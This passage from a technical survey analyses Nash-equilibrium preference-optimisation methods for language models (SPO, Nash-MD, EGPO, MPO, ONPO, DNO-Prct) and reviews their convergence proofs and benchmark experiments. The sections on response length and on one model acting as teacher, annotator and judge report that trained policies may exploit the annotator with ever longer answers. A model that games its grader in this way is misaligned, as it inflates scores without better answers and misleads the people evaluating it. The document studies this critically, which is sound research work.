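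A developer could also train one new model to imitate replies drawn from the mixture. This preserves the guarantee up to the imitation error, but the developer still has to store the old policies or enough of their replies to train on.

Picking the best checkpoint, as DNO does, loses the guarantee, because a good average can consist entirely of poor policies. Of the first hundred policies in the example, the one from round 16 is the hardest to beat, and its best opponent wins 52.7% of comparisons against it. Against the average of all hundred, the best opponent wins 50.8%. Finding round 16 would also require testing each checkpoint against every possible opponent. Validation against the starting policy would select round 93, which wins 58.6% of those comparisons but loses 58.8% of its comparisons with "always c".

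### A game with a KL penalty

One way to make the last policy converge is to change the game. Each player now pays for moving away from a reference policy:

V_β(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

This *regularised game* has a unique equilibrium π_β, in which both players use the same policy. As Horwitz and colleagues point out, several methods for language models all aim at the same fixed point:

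π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β)

The equilibrium is generally not the minimax winner, but the distance has a limit. Both players use π_β in equilibrium, so V_β equals 1/2 there, and no opponent can raise it by switching to another policy. Rearranging gives, for every opponent π',

P(π' ≻ π_β) ≤ 1/2 + β · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)]

With a uniform reference over |Y| responses, no opponent wins more than 1/2 + β·log|Y|. For the running example:

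| β | Equilibrium of the regularised game (a, b, c) | Best opponent's win rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366, 0.308, 0.326 | 59.1% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.434, 0.148, 0.418 | 51.7% | 61.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.306, 0.134, 0.560 | 50.4% | 51.1% |

For a language model, the limit on an opponent's win rate depends on how far the opponent is from the reference. An opponent that gives no response more than 1,000 times as often as the reference does can win at most 53.5% of its comparisons at β = 0.005, but at β = 0.1 the limit is useless. If a developer wants the penalty in order to preserve abilities the model already has, the equilibrium of the regularised game is the actual target, not an approximation.

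#### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference and then updates the mixture against itself:

q_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ q_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ q_t))

The mixing step multiplies the divergence from the equilibrium by about 1 − ηβ. The exponential step can increase the divergence, as before, but only by order η². The two effects balance when the divergence is of order η/β, and the last policy gets this close without any stored history. If the step size shrinks suitably as the number of rounds T grows, the divergence falls roughly as 1/T.

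The same proof doesn't apply exactly to a language model, because normalising a geometric mixture over whole replies is intractable, and mixing the two models' probabilities token by token gives a somewhat different policy. Rosset and colleagues note that DNO's regression could fit the Nash-MD update instead of SPO's, which would give DNO a guarantee for its last policy in the regularised game.

#### Online IPO and neural networks

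These results treat each response's probability as freely adjustable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) instead studies gradient steps on a policy's parameters. It proves that the last policy of online IPO converges to the regularised equilibrium if βm ≥ G², where G bounds how quickly the policy changes with its parameters and m measures how steep the objective remains away from its minimum. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough for the network being trained. With noisy comparisons, the proof also requires batches that grow over time, because the best response changes whenever the policy does.

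A second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy, removes the condition on β. An inner loop trains the policy under both penalties, and an outer loop then updates the recent version. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the policy's parameters as the recent version. The theory covers simple softmax policies and some richer families, but its assumptions are hard to check for a large network.

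#### Extragradient updates

EGPO keeps the KL penalty and adds a trial step. It computes a provisional policy, measures every response against that policy, and then makes the real update from the original starting point:

π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+½}))

The plain update responds to the opponent's previous policy, which pushes it outwards on a circle. The trial step lets EGPO respond to a rough estimate of the opponent's next policy. With exact updates, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ηβ each round, which is called a *linear* rate in optimisation. Random noise in the estimated win rates adds a constant error but doesn't change this rate.

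The proof requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). For three responses and β = 0.1, η can be 0.14, and a tenfold reduction takes about 160 rounds. For a million responses, η has to be below 0.0000005, and the same reduction takes about 46 million rounds. The theorem thus explains why the trial step stabilises training, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many rounds a language model would need.

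EGPO can also approach the original minimax winner if the reference is uniform and β is small enough. The number of rounds needed for an error of ε then grows roughly as 1/ε, apart from a factor of |Y| that enters through the step size. For the running example, the bound guarantees that the best opponent's win rate is at most 52.5% after about 6,900 rounds. This is no faster than the SPO bounds at this accuracy, but the EGPO bound applies to the last policy.

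Horwitz and colleagues extend the extragradient method to their risk-sensitive games. The shrinking factor becomes 1 − ημ, where μ is β minus an amount that depends on the risk measure. A developer who wants to be more cautious about bad outcomes may therefore need a stronger KL penalty to keep the convergence.

### Moving the reference policy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, try to get rid of the penalty's bias by moving the reference. Their method, MPO, treats the reference as a magnet. Each update maximises

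P(π ≻ π_k) − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the current policy. For a fixed magnet and η ≤ α/L², where L measures how strongly the payoffs respond to changes in policy, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ηα) per round. MPO then moves the magnet to that equilibrium and solves the next game. Each solution is closer to the original minimax winner than the one before. In the running example with α = 0.1, the divergence falls from 0.143 for the uniform policy to 0.054 after the first game and 0.027 after the second.

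The sequence converges to a minimax winner of the original game, but the theorem gives no overall rate. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists MPO as needing about 1/ε² rounds. A fixed magnet would also need about 1/ε² rounds if α shrank in proportion to ε, because the step size η would have to shrink too and the product ηα would fall as ε². EGPO needs only about 1/ε rounds because its step size doesn't have to shrink with the penalty.

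Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover the practical version of MPO. To save memory, this version also uses the magnet as the opponent, and replaces it with the current policy only after a set number of iterations. Between replacements, training therefore maximises P(π ≻ π_ref) − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref). If this training ran to completion, the result would be the plain exponential update, whose last policy drifts away from the minimax winner. In practice, training may stop well before that point.

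### Predicting the next reward

The methods so far add a penalty to the game. *Optimistic* updates leave the game alone and predict how the opponent will move. They assume that the next rewards will resemble the latest ones, and so count the latest rewards twice:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(η · [r_1(y) + … + r_t(y) + r_t(y)])

The next round replaces the extra copy of r_{t−1} with an extra copy of the newest rewards, r_t. This is equivalent to an exponential update of π_t with 2r_t − r_{t−1} as the reward, so a response whose reward is falling loses probability sooner than it would with r_t alone.

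Near the running example's minimax winner, the plain update with η = 1 multiplies the policy's distance from the winner by about 1.023 per round. The optimistic update multiplies it by about 0.976, so the distance halves about every 28 rounds, which is roughly one lap of the circle.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this update to language models under the name ONPO. It proves that the gap of the *average* policy falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. The extra errors in the regret come from changes in the rewards between rounds. In self-play, the rewards change only when the policy does, and a negative term in the bound, which grows with the policy's movement, cancels these errors. With three responses, the optimistic bound requires 84 rounds to guarantee that no opponent beats the average policy more than 52.5%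 of the time, while the plain bound requires about 7,030. The fast rate also needs only one learner, unlike the alternating play that Nan and Kroer analysed.

ONPO trains two models per round on the same on-policy pairs. The first is the ordinary update, which keeps the running total, and the second adds the prediction. ONPO needs no more comparisons than INPO, but about twice as much training. It outputs its last policy, although the theorem is about the average policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that the last policy may not converge without a KL penalty in the game.

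#### A linear rate in the original game

Chen, Zhou and colleagues study the same optimistic update and fill part of this gap. They prove that if some minimax winner gives every response positive probability, the last policy converges to a minimax winner of the original game at a linear rate after an initial "burn-in" period. In the units used here, η times the largest margin must be below 1/2, so the running example would need η below 0.625.

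A 2020 analysis had already proved a linear rate when the equilibrium is unique, but its burn-in time contained the factor exp(4·log|Y|/p), where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In the running example, with p = 1/7, that factor is about 20 trillion. The new bound is only polynomial in 1/p, though with powers as high as the sixth. The burn-in is long because a response's probability can become extremely small before the response is needed again, and then take many rounds to recover.

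The condition on the equilibrium is demanding for language models because every response, including gibberish and false answers, would have to tie with the minimax winner. The constants can't be removed altogether, since a 2024 result cited by Chen, Zhou and colleagues shows that the last policy of optimistic updates can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two options.

#### Making the average the last policy

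Cai and colleagues take a more direct route, with a general recipe that turns convergence of the average into convergence of the last policy. In each round, the player actually plays the average of everything an internal learner has produced so far. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so the player can recover the reward against the internal learner's newest policy:

r_t = t · r̄_t − (t − 1) · r̄_{t−1}

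where r̄_t is the reward against the average after t rounds. The internal learner therefore behaves as if it had played the game itself. With optimistic updates inside, the gap of the policy played in round T is of order log|Y|/T, in the original game and without any condition on the equilibrium.

For language models, this doesn't solve the storage problem, because the last policy is still a mixture of all earlier policies and one network would have to learn to imitate it. The subtraction also multiplies any noise in the rewards by about t. When players see only the results of the options they try, Cai and colleagues prove a slower rate of about T^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. An engineer who controls both players can avoid the subtraction by comparing responses with the internal policy directly.

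#### Which game each method solves

The table compares the guarantees for exact updates, ignoring logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. The error is a KL divergence for Nash-MD and can be the duality gap for the others.

| Method | Game | Policy with the guarantee | Rounds for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Original | Average | 1/ε² |
| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/ε |
| Optimistic updates, if an equilibrium uses every response | Original | Last | log(1/ε) after burn-in |
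| Cai and colleagues' reduction | Original | Last, itself a running average | 1/ε |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | 1/ε |
| EGPO, fixed β | Regularised | Last | log(1/ε) |
| EGPO, small β and uniform reference | Original | Last | 1/ε |
| MPO, moving reference | Original | Last | Eventual convergence |

### Tests of the last policy

In small simulated games, *EGPO* found the steady exponential convergence that its theorem predicts. The method's advantage was largest at β = 0.01, the hardest setting. With stronger penalties, the plain KL-penalized update did about as well. This fits the theory, since a strong penalty already stops the circling and the trial step then adds little.

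The same paper fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts about safety. A second model of the same size supplied the preferences in both training and testing. The theory requires uniform sampling, but the experiment sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. The two best checkpoints of each method were selected for comparison. EGPO beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70–72% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 53–56% of the time against Nash-MD and 51–53% against MPO.

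MPO also beat Nash-MD directly, with a win rate of 51–54%, despite its lower win rate against the reference. Comparing two policies directly can therefore rank them differently from comparing their win rates against a fixed opponent. These results don't form a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, although the paper calls them non-transitive. The tests involved only a few trained opponents, so they don't measure how well the strongest possible opponent would do against EGPO's last policy.

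Wang and colleagues trained an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds, also for safety. GPT-4o preferred the result to the starting model in 79.5% of comparisons and preferred the starting model in 9.6%. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% of comparisons, and most were tied. Keeping the reference fixed also did worse than updating it. They took this to confirm that a fixed reference leads only to the regularised equilibrium. But updating the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which could raise safety scores even if the preferences contained no cycles.

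## Direct Nash Optimization on language models

The exact DNO loss needs an accurate win rate for every response in the training data. For their language-model experiments, Rosset and colleagues used a simpler procedure, DNO-Prct, in which a large model grades a few responses to each prompt and the policy learns from pairs with clearly different grades. They suggest that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" of this kind could approach the minimax winner of any preference function. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the procedure on two other models. Benchmark scores rose in both sets of experiments, but most of the reasons to expect the exact algorithm to approach the minimax winner do not apply to the simplified procedure.

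### One round of DNO-Prct

The procedure needs a stronger model, the *teacher*, which writes one response to every prompt. In the main experiments of both papers, the teacher was also the annotator. A round has six steps:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Add the teacher's response.
3. Show all six to the annotator in a single query and ask for a grade from 0 to 6 for each. The rubric adds a point for each of six criteria, which cover matters such as relevance, correctness and concision.
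4. Form training pairs. The winner needs a grade of at least 5, and the loser's grade must be at least two points lower. Rosset and colleagues accept a gap of one point if the current policy wrote the winner.
5. Mix in old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% of those from the round before, and so on. This step is called *look-back*.
6. Train the policy on these pairs for at most one pass with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference.

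The next round uses new prompts. At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

| | Exact DNO | DNO-Prct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Uniform | A fine-tuned language model |
| Reward of a response | Win rate against π_t | Grade from 0 to 6 |
| Training pairs | Any source with good coverage | Pairs with a large gap in grades, some from earlier rounds |
| Target for the winner | σ(difference in win rates), at most 0.73 | 1 |
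| Result | Mixture of all policies | One selected policy |

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) lists DNO-Prct as an online variant of DPO that uses the current policy as its reference. Any advantage DNO-Prct has over ordinary iterative DPO must therefore come from how it selects preference pairs.

### Why the target has to be rescaled

A response's win rate against the current policy, w(y), equals (1 + r_t)/2. The exact loss trains the policy to predict σ(w(y₁) − w(y₂)) for each pair. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, when y₁ always wins and y₂ always loses. In the first round of the three-option example, the target for a against b is σ(0.167) ≈ 0.54. The DPO loss uses a target of 1 for every pair.

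Rosset and colleagues close this gap by multiplying both the rewards and the KL weight by a constant c. The exponential update depends only on the ratio of the two, so its solution doesn't change, but the target becomes σ(c · (w(y₁) − w(y₂))), which approaches 1 as c grows. The regression needs more data when c is large, so they keep only pairs with a large difference in w, for which a smaller c is enough.

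This implies a very large step. For a win-rate gap of one half, a target of 0.95 requires c = 5.9, so the coefficient β in the DPO loss is 5.9 times the original KL weight. Tsai and colleagues used β = 0.1, which implies an original weight of 0.017 and a step size η of about 29, compared with 1 in the worked examples. A policy that fitted this target would have raised the odds of the winner over the loser by a factor of e^29, or several trillion. Training stops long before that, but DPO's loss approximates the exact loss only when the intended step is enormous, while SPO's guarantee relies on small steps.

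The approximation also discards the size of the gap between the two responses' grades. Tsai and colleagues point out that every pair has the same weight in the gradient at the start of a round, because the policy then equals its reference. A pair graded 6 and 0 therefore counts as much as one graded 5 and 3. REBEL's lead over iterative DPO on summaries suggests that the size of the gap is useful information.

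Filtering by win-rate gap would also tend to discard pairs from prompts where preferences are circular. Under the uniform policy, a, b and c have win rates of 60%, 43% and 47%, so no gap exceeds 17 points. Under the minimax winner, all three win rates are 50%. A filter requiring a gap of 50 points would discard every pair from this prompt in both cases. The pairs that pass come mostly from prompts where some responses are plainly better than others, and a scalar reward would usually rank those responses correctly.

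### Grades in place of win rates

The published algorithm ranks the six responses by their pairwise win rates, but the experiments used grades. Grading takes one query per prompt, or 64,000 queries for UltraFeedback, the public dataset used in both papers. Comparing every pair would take about 960,000 judgments.

The same gap in grades can correspond to very different gaps in win rates. Suppose the response with the higher grade always wins. If the grades are 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first response beats all five others and the second beats four of them, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the grades are 5, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the first beats all five others and the second beats none, a gap of 100 points. DNO-Prct treats the pair graded 5 and 3 identically in both cases. Tsai and colleagues call the filter a modelling approximation and say they did not measure its validity.

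Like any scalar score, grades also cannot record circular preferences, which occur in pairwise judgments by language models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers of different models, generally more often when the models were close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo was even less consistent, apparently because it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases instead. Some of what the grades leave out is therefore probably noise.

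Rosset and colleagues defend the grades as a best-effort version of a general preference model, because the annotator sees all the candidates side by side. A response's grade could then depend on the other candidates. This may be why the teacher's average grade fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds while the policy improved, even though the teacher had written its responses in advance. But each round used different prompts, so the drop may instead reflect harder prompts in later rounds.

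### The teacher as an opponent

Under the exact loss, training on the teacher's responses is harmless because the regression target is still the win rate against π_t. The source of the pairs does affect how much data the regression needs, and the teacher may improve coverage by supplying good responses that the policy would almost never generate.

In DNO-Prct, however, each of the policy's responses is compared with four others from the policy and one from the teacher, so its win rate is estimated against a mixture of 80% current policy and 20% teacher.

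In the running example, this can change where training ends, even with exact updates. If the teacher always answers b, then b makes up at least 20% of the opponents, whatever the policy does. When b's share is q, the reward of a exceeds that of c by 1.4q − 0.2, which is at least 0.08. The policy therefore answers c less and less often, and once c is rare enough, the probability of a also grows relative to that of b. Training converges to always answering a, although c beats a in 60% of comparisons. The minimax winner answers c most often, but here c loses too often to the teacher.

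If the preferences come from a scalar score, adding the teacher doesn't change which response does best, so the problem arises only for the preferences DNO was designed to handle.

### Pairs from earlier rounds

Look-back reuses pairs from earlier rounds to try to stop the policy from returning to errors that those rounds had corrected. Exact updates already take every earlier round into account, so reusing old pairs gives early opponents extra weight.

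Old pairs can make up a large share of the data because the number of new pairs shrinks as the policy improves. In the Mistral run of Tsai and colleagues, the three rounds produced 63,978, 50,911 and 27,261 new pairs. Their rule can also carry old pairs forward more than once, so the third round could include up to about 30,600 of them. More than half of the data in that nominally on-policy round may therefore have come from earlier policies.

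### Three to six rounds and one checkpoint

Rosset and colleagues trained for three rounds in most experiments and six in the largest. Even after six rounds, the SPO bound is too loose to be informative. It also applies to the mixture of all policies, not to the policy that scores best on validation data.

More rounds would not necessarily help. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when preferences contain a Condorcet cycle, repeated DPO can, under some settings, keep oscillating around the equilibrium, so the last policy doesn't converge.

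Corby Rosset told the Microsoft Research Forum that DNO is "theoretically guaranteed to monotonically approach the Nash equilibrium". The DNO paper proves less, because a policy can beat its predecessor without getting closer to the equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical procedure inherits neither the exact algorithm's monotonic improvement nor its convergence on average.

### The Orca-2.5 experiments

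In 2024, Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on example answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher and annotator, and also the judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0. They compared DNO-Prct with two stricter rules for choosing response pairs. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always treats the teacher's response as the winner, without grading. DNO-Restrictive grades the responses but keeps only the pairs that the teacher wins.

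| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 7.0 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5 | 18.2 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN | 16.2 | 16.1 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.6 | 19.2 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Prct | 22.6 | 25.0 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO-Prct led offline DPO by 6.8 points on the raw score but by only 3.1 after the length adjustment. Its lead over DNO-Restrictive shrank from 5.8 points to 1.0. Longer responses therefore seem to account for much of the raw advantage.

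SPIN's labeling method probably explains its result. By the third round, the policy's response beat the teacher's in 64% of DNO-Prct's new pairs. SPIN would wrongly label the teacher's response as the better one in all such pairs.

Another run helps separate the effect of iteration from that of the data. Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the starting model on them once. The resulting model's length-adjusted score was 18.6%, four points below the round-by-round version's, which suggests that the order of training and the moving reference matter. It had the best MT-Bench score of all, 7.70, but that benchmark has only 80 questions.

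With the margin filter, offline DPO trained on only the 42,000 pairs with a clear gap and reached a win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% when trained on all 63,000 pairs. The sampling error of each win rate is about one point, so this is modest support for filtering.

#### Ten times as many prompts

The largest run used 600,000 prompts, divided equally among six rounds. Its length-adjusted win rates after each round were 9.0%, 14.6%, 21.8%, 22.9%, 32.1% and 33.1%. After three rounds, this run was no better than the main one, which had used a fifth as many prompts by then. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data in each, though they did not test this thoroughly.

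The abstract describes the gain as from 7% to 33%, but the first figure is a raw win rate and the second is length-adjusted. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%. The MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97. Each round cost about $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for grading, or $240,000 over six rounds, excluding training.

#### Arithmetic and length

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy in the main run fell from 63.5% to 57.2%, 56.2% and finally 54.2%. Rosset and colleagues had expected no loss on reasoning tests. The average over six such tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, mostly because of a 12-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. In his talk, Rosset illustrated self-improvement with a geometry problem in which training had corrected an arithmetic slip, but this example was probably not typical, given the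 fall in GSM8K accuracy.

Responses also became much longer. They averaged 162 words on the training prompts for the starting model, 671 after one round of training, and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues regard the increase as computation wasted on a spurious signal and say they wished they could control it better. The annotator's rubric explicitly rewards concise answers, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the increase.

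### The re-implementation on Llama and Mistral

Tsai and colleagues at the software company Synopsys found no earlier independent re-implementation of DNO-Prct. They ran their experiments in the second half of 2024, with GPT-4o as teacher and annotator, and trained small sets of added weights instead of whole networks. They relaxed the margin to one point, but only when the policy's response beat the teacher's.

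GPT-4o judged each model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts against GPT-4o's own answers and those of an older model, GPT-4-0613. This differs from the standard set-up, so the scores are not comparable with the public leaderboard or with the Orca-2.5 results.

| Model | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-0613 (%) | Average length (characters) |
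|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 2,237 |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 3,281 |
| DNO-Prct, round 2 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 64.9 | 3,626 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 3,786 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 37.6 | 66.4 | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4 | 39.9 | 55.2 | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, start | 6.8 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 1,375 |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 33.6 | 2,424 |
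| DNO-Prct, round 2 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 38.7 | 5,365 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1 | 5.9 | 23.3 | 1,465 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.1 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 1,464 |

Both models improved against GPT-4o in every round. The trained Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 416. It scored higher than a Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters, though Tsai and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

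The choice of opponent affected the other rankings. Against GPT-4-0613, offline DPO had a higher length-adjusted score than the first two rounds of DNO-Prct, and Mistral stopped improving after the second round.

These experiments don't show how DNO-Prct compares with its main competitors. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO and online DPO, but after a search over only two learning rates, both Llama models scored slightly below the starting model, and they draw no conclusion about either method. Changing the learning rate generally shifted win rates by 5 to 10 points. They don't say whether they chose it using the same benchmark scores they report. If they did, the results are somewhat optimistic.

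A full run needed about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half for the teacher's responses and half for grading, and took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

#### Open-weight annotators

Tsai and colleagues repeated the training with open-weight annotators, using Llama 3.1 70B to grade for the Llama model and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral model. Against GPT-4o, the Llama model's final length-adjusted score was 40.1%, which preserves 62% of its original gain, and the Mistral model's was 16.3%, which preserves 82%. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama model kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral model did as well as it had with GPT-4o's grades.

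Grading therefore doesn't require a proprietary model. It is unclear whether the whole procedure does, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses. The Mistral run also did not improve after reaching 16.4% in its first round.

#### Removing one part at a time

In a separate set of Llama runs, Tsai and colleagues changed individual parts of the procedure. The scores are against GPT-4o after three rounds:

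| Version | Length-adjusted (%) | Raw (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always wins, as in SPIN | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

The version without look-back started from a different checkpoint. Its length-adjusted score was 9.9 points lower than that of a full run from the same checkpoint, and its raw score was 3.5 points lower.

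Every part of the procedure seems to improve the length-adjusted score, but most of the raw scores barely differ. The full procedure also produced the longest responses. AlpacaEval adjusts for length with a regression that estimates how much length influences the judge. The apparent benefit of each part depends heavily on this regression, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether it works for such long responses.

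They also varied the minimum gap in grades from one point to five. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815 as the gap grew, but the length-adjusted score stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with no clear trend. A stricter filter should make DPO's loss approximate the exact loss more closely, but the benchmark showed no benefit. The number of training steps and the mix of pairs also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of a closer approximation.

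Differences between single runs should be interpreted cautiously because Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once and could not measure the variation between runs. With the same standard gap of two points, the run in the filter experiment scored 37.7% and the full procedure in the table scored 43.9%. The two used different scripts and limits on training steps, and the difference of about six percentage points is as large as some of the effects attributed to removing a part.

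### One model as teacher, annotator and judge

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, graded the candidates, judged the benchmark responses and was one of the two opponents. A policy could therefore score higher by resembling GPT-4o without giving better answers.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias by training small models, the students, on data from different large models and having each large model judge the results. Its leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 that had learned to imitate responses, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a student with an average win rate of 40% would get about 49% from its own teacher and about 31% from the other judge.

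Tsai and colleagues cite this figure as a warning about their own results, but it may overstate the bias. Li and colleagues found a score of only 5.2% when the students were trained with DPO on pairs labeled by the larger model. DNO-Prct falls between the two cases because it uses the DPO loss, but GPT-4o wrote the winning response in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round.

The runs with open-weight annotators are only a partial check, because GPT-4o still judged the results. The Llama model lost about five points when Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as annotator. This could be because GPT-4o graded the responses better as annotator or because it favored its own style as judge. Li and colleagues found close to zero leakage between GPT-4o and the later Llama 3.3 70B in their imitation experiments, which makes better grading a plausible explanation.

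The growth in length is another reason for doubt. Mistral's responses became more than five times as long, and about 5% of the trained Llama model's responses reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. GPT-4o's own responses to the Mistral training prompts averaged 1,100 to 1,450 characters, so the policies were not copying its length. Tsai and colleagues note that exploiting the annotator would produce the same pattern, though longer answers can also be more informative. Comparing responses of equal length, or using a judge from another company, would help settle the matter.

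### Better scores and the minimax winner

The experiments are reasonable evidence that repeated preference training works. Two teams improved three base models over several rounds, and DNO-Prct generally finished ahead of offline DPO. It is less clear how much of this comes from sampling fresh responses. Without the teacher's responses, the Llama model reached 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, so the teacher may account for most of the advantage. The two runs had different data and training budgets. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a comparison with offline training on the first round's pairs for the same number of steps.

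The experiment on the number of samples is more informative about the minimax winner than the headline scores are. With one, three, five and seven responses per prompt, the length-adjusted scores were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. In the one-response run, all 6,733 training pairs compared the policy's response with one from the teacher, GPT-4o. That run therefore had no self-play, the part of the method that leads to the minimax winner in theory, but it scored about as high as the others.

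One would expect this if the preferences nearly followed a single score, because training against any sensible opponent would then favour the same responses. It could also mean that a benchmark with fixed opponents cannot detect the benefit of self-play.

Telling these explanations apart would require finding prompts on which the annotator's pairwise preferences form a cycle and measuring how well the strongest available opponent does against each policy. Even comparing the checkpoints with one another would show whether later policies lose to earlier ones. Neither paper reports such a test, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate intransitive preferences or the mixture of policies that the guarantee covers.

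## Errors in the learned preferences

SPO, DNO, INPO and related methods aim for the minimax winner of the preference function they are given. For language models, that function is usually a trained model's estimate of what people prefer, so even perfect optimisation finds the minimax winner for slightly wrong preferences. How much this matters depends on how large the errors are and which pairs of responses they affect.

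### A bound for small errors

Let P be the true preference function and P̂ the learned one, and suppose that no learned probability is off by more than ε. Let π̂ be a minimax winner of P̂. A win rate between two policies is an average of probabilities over pairs of responses, so replacing P̂ with P changes it by at most ε. For every competitor π',

P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε

With ε = 0.05, no competitor wins more than 55% of its comparisons with π̂. The duality gap is at most 4ε. If training stops early and leaves a gap of g in the learned game, π̂'s win rate against any competitor is at least 1/2 − g/4 − ε. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same averaging step in a proof and tightens it slightly, because a response always ties with itself and those pairs contribute no error.

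The bound can be very pessimistic. Flipping each judgment with probability 0.2 lowers P(a ≻ b) in the running example from 0.9 to 0.74, an error of 0.16. But random flips like those in SPO's robot experiments don't change the minimax winner.

### Errors outside the training data

The bound requires a limit on the largest error over all pairs of responses, but testing a preference model on held-out comparisons only measures its average error on pairs like those in the training data.

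As in REBEL's regression, a small average error is enough if the policies stay close to the data. Against a particular competitor, the loss is at most the average error over pairs with one response from π̂ and one from the competitor. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.02 on pairs of responses drawn independently from some source, and neither policy gives any response more than 5 times as often as that source does. The loss is then at most √(5 · 5) · 0.02 = 0.1. If the ratio is 50 for both policies, the bound rises to 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

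Optimisation also favours responses whose win rates the learned model overestimates. Suppose the running example had a fourth response d, of a kind absent from the training data, which loses to a, b and c 95% of the time but is predicted to beat each of them 55% of the time. The minimax winner of the learned game would then be "always d". The opposite error would do less harm, because training would only steer the policy away from the underestimated response.

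### One changed preference

Even a small error on a familiar pair can change the policy a great deal. In the running example, c beats a 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if the learned model gets only this probability wrong:

| Learned P(c ≻ a) | Computed policy (a, b, c) | Best opponent's true win rate | Limit from the ε-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.267, 0.200, 0.533 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
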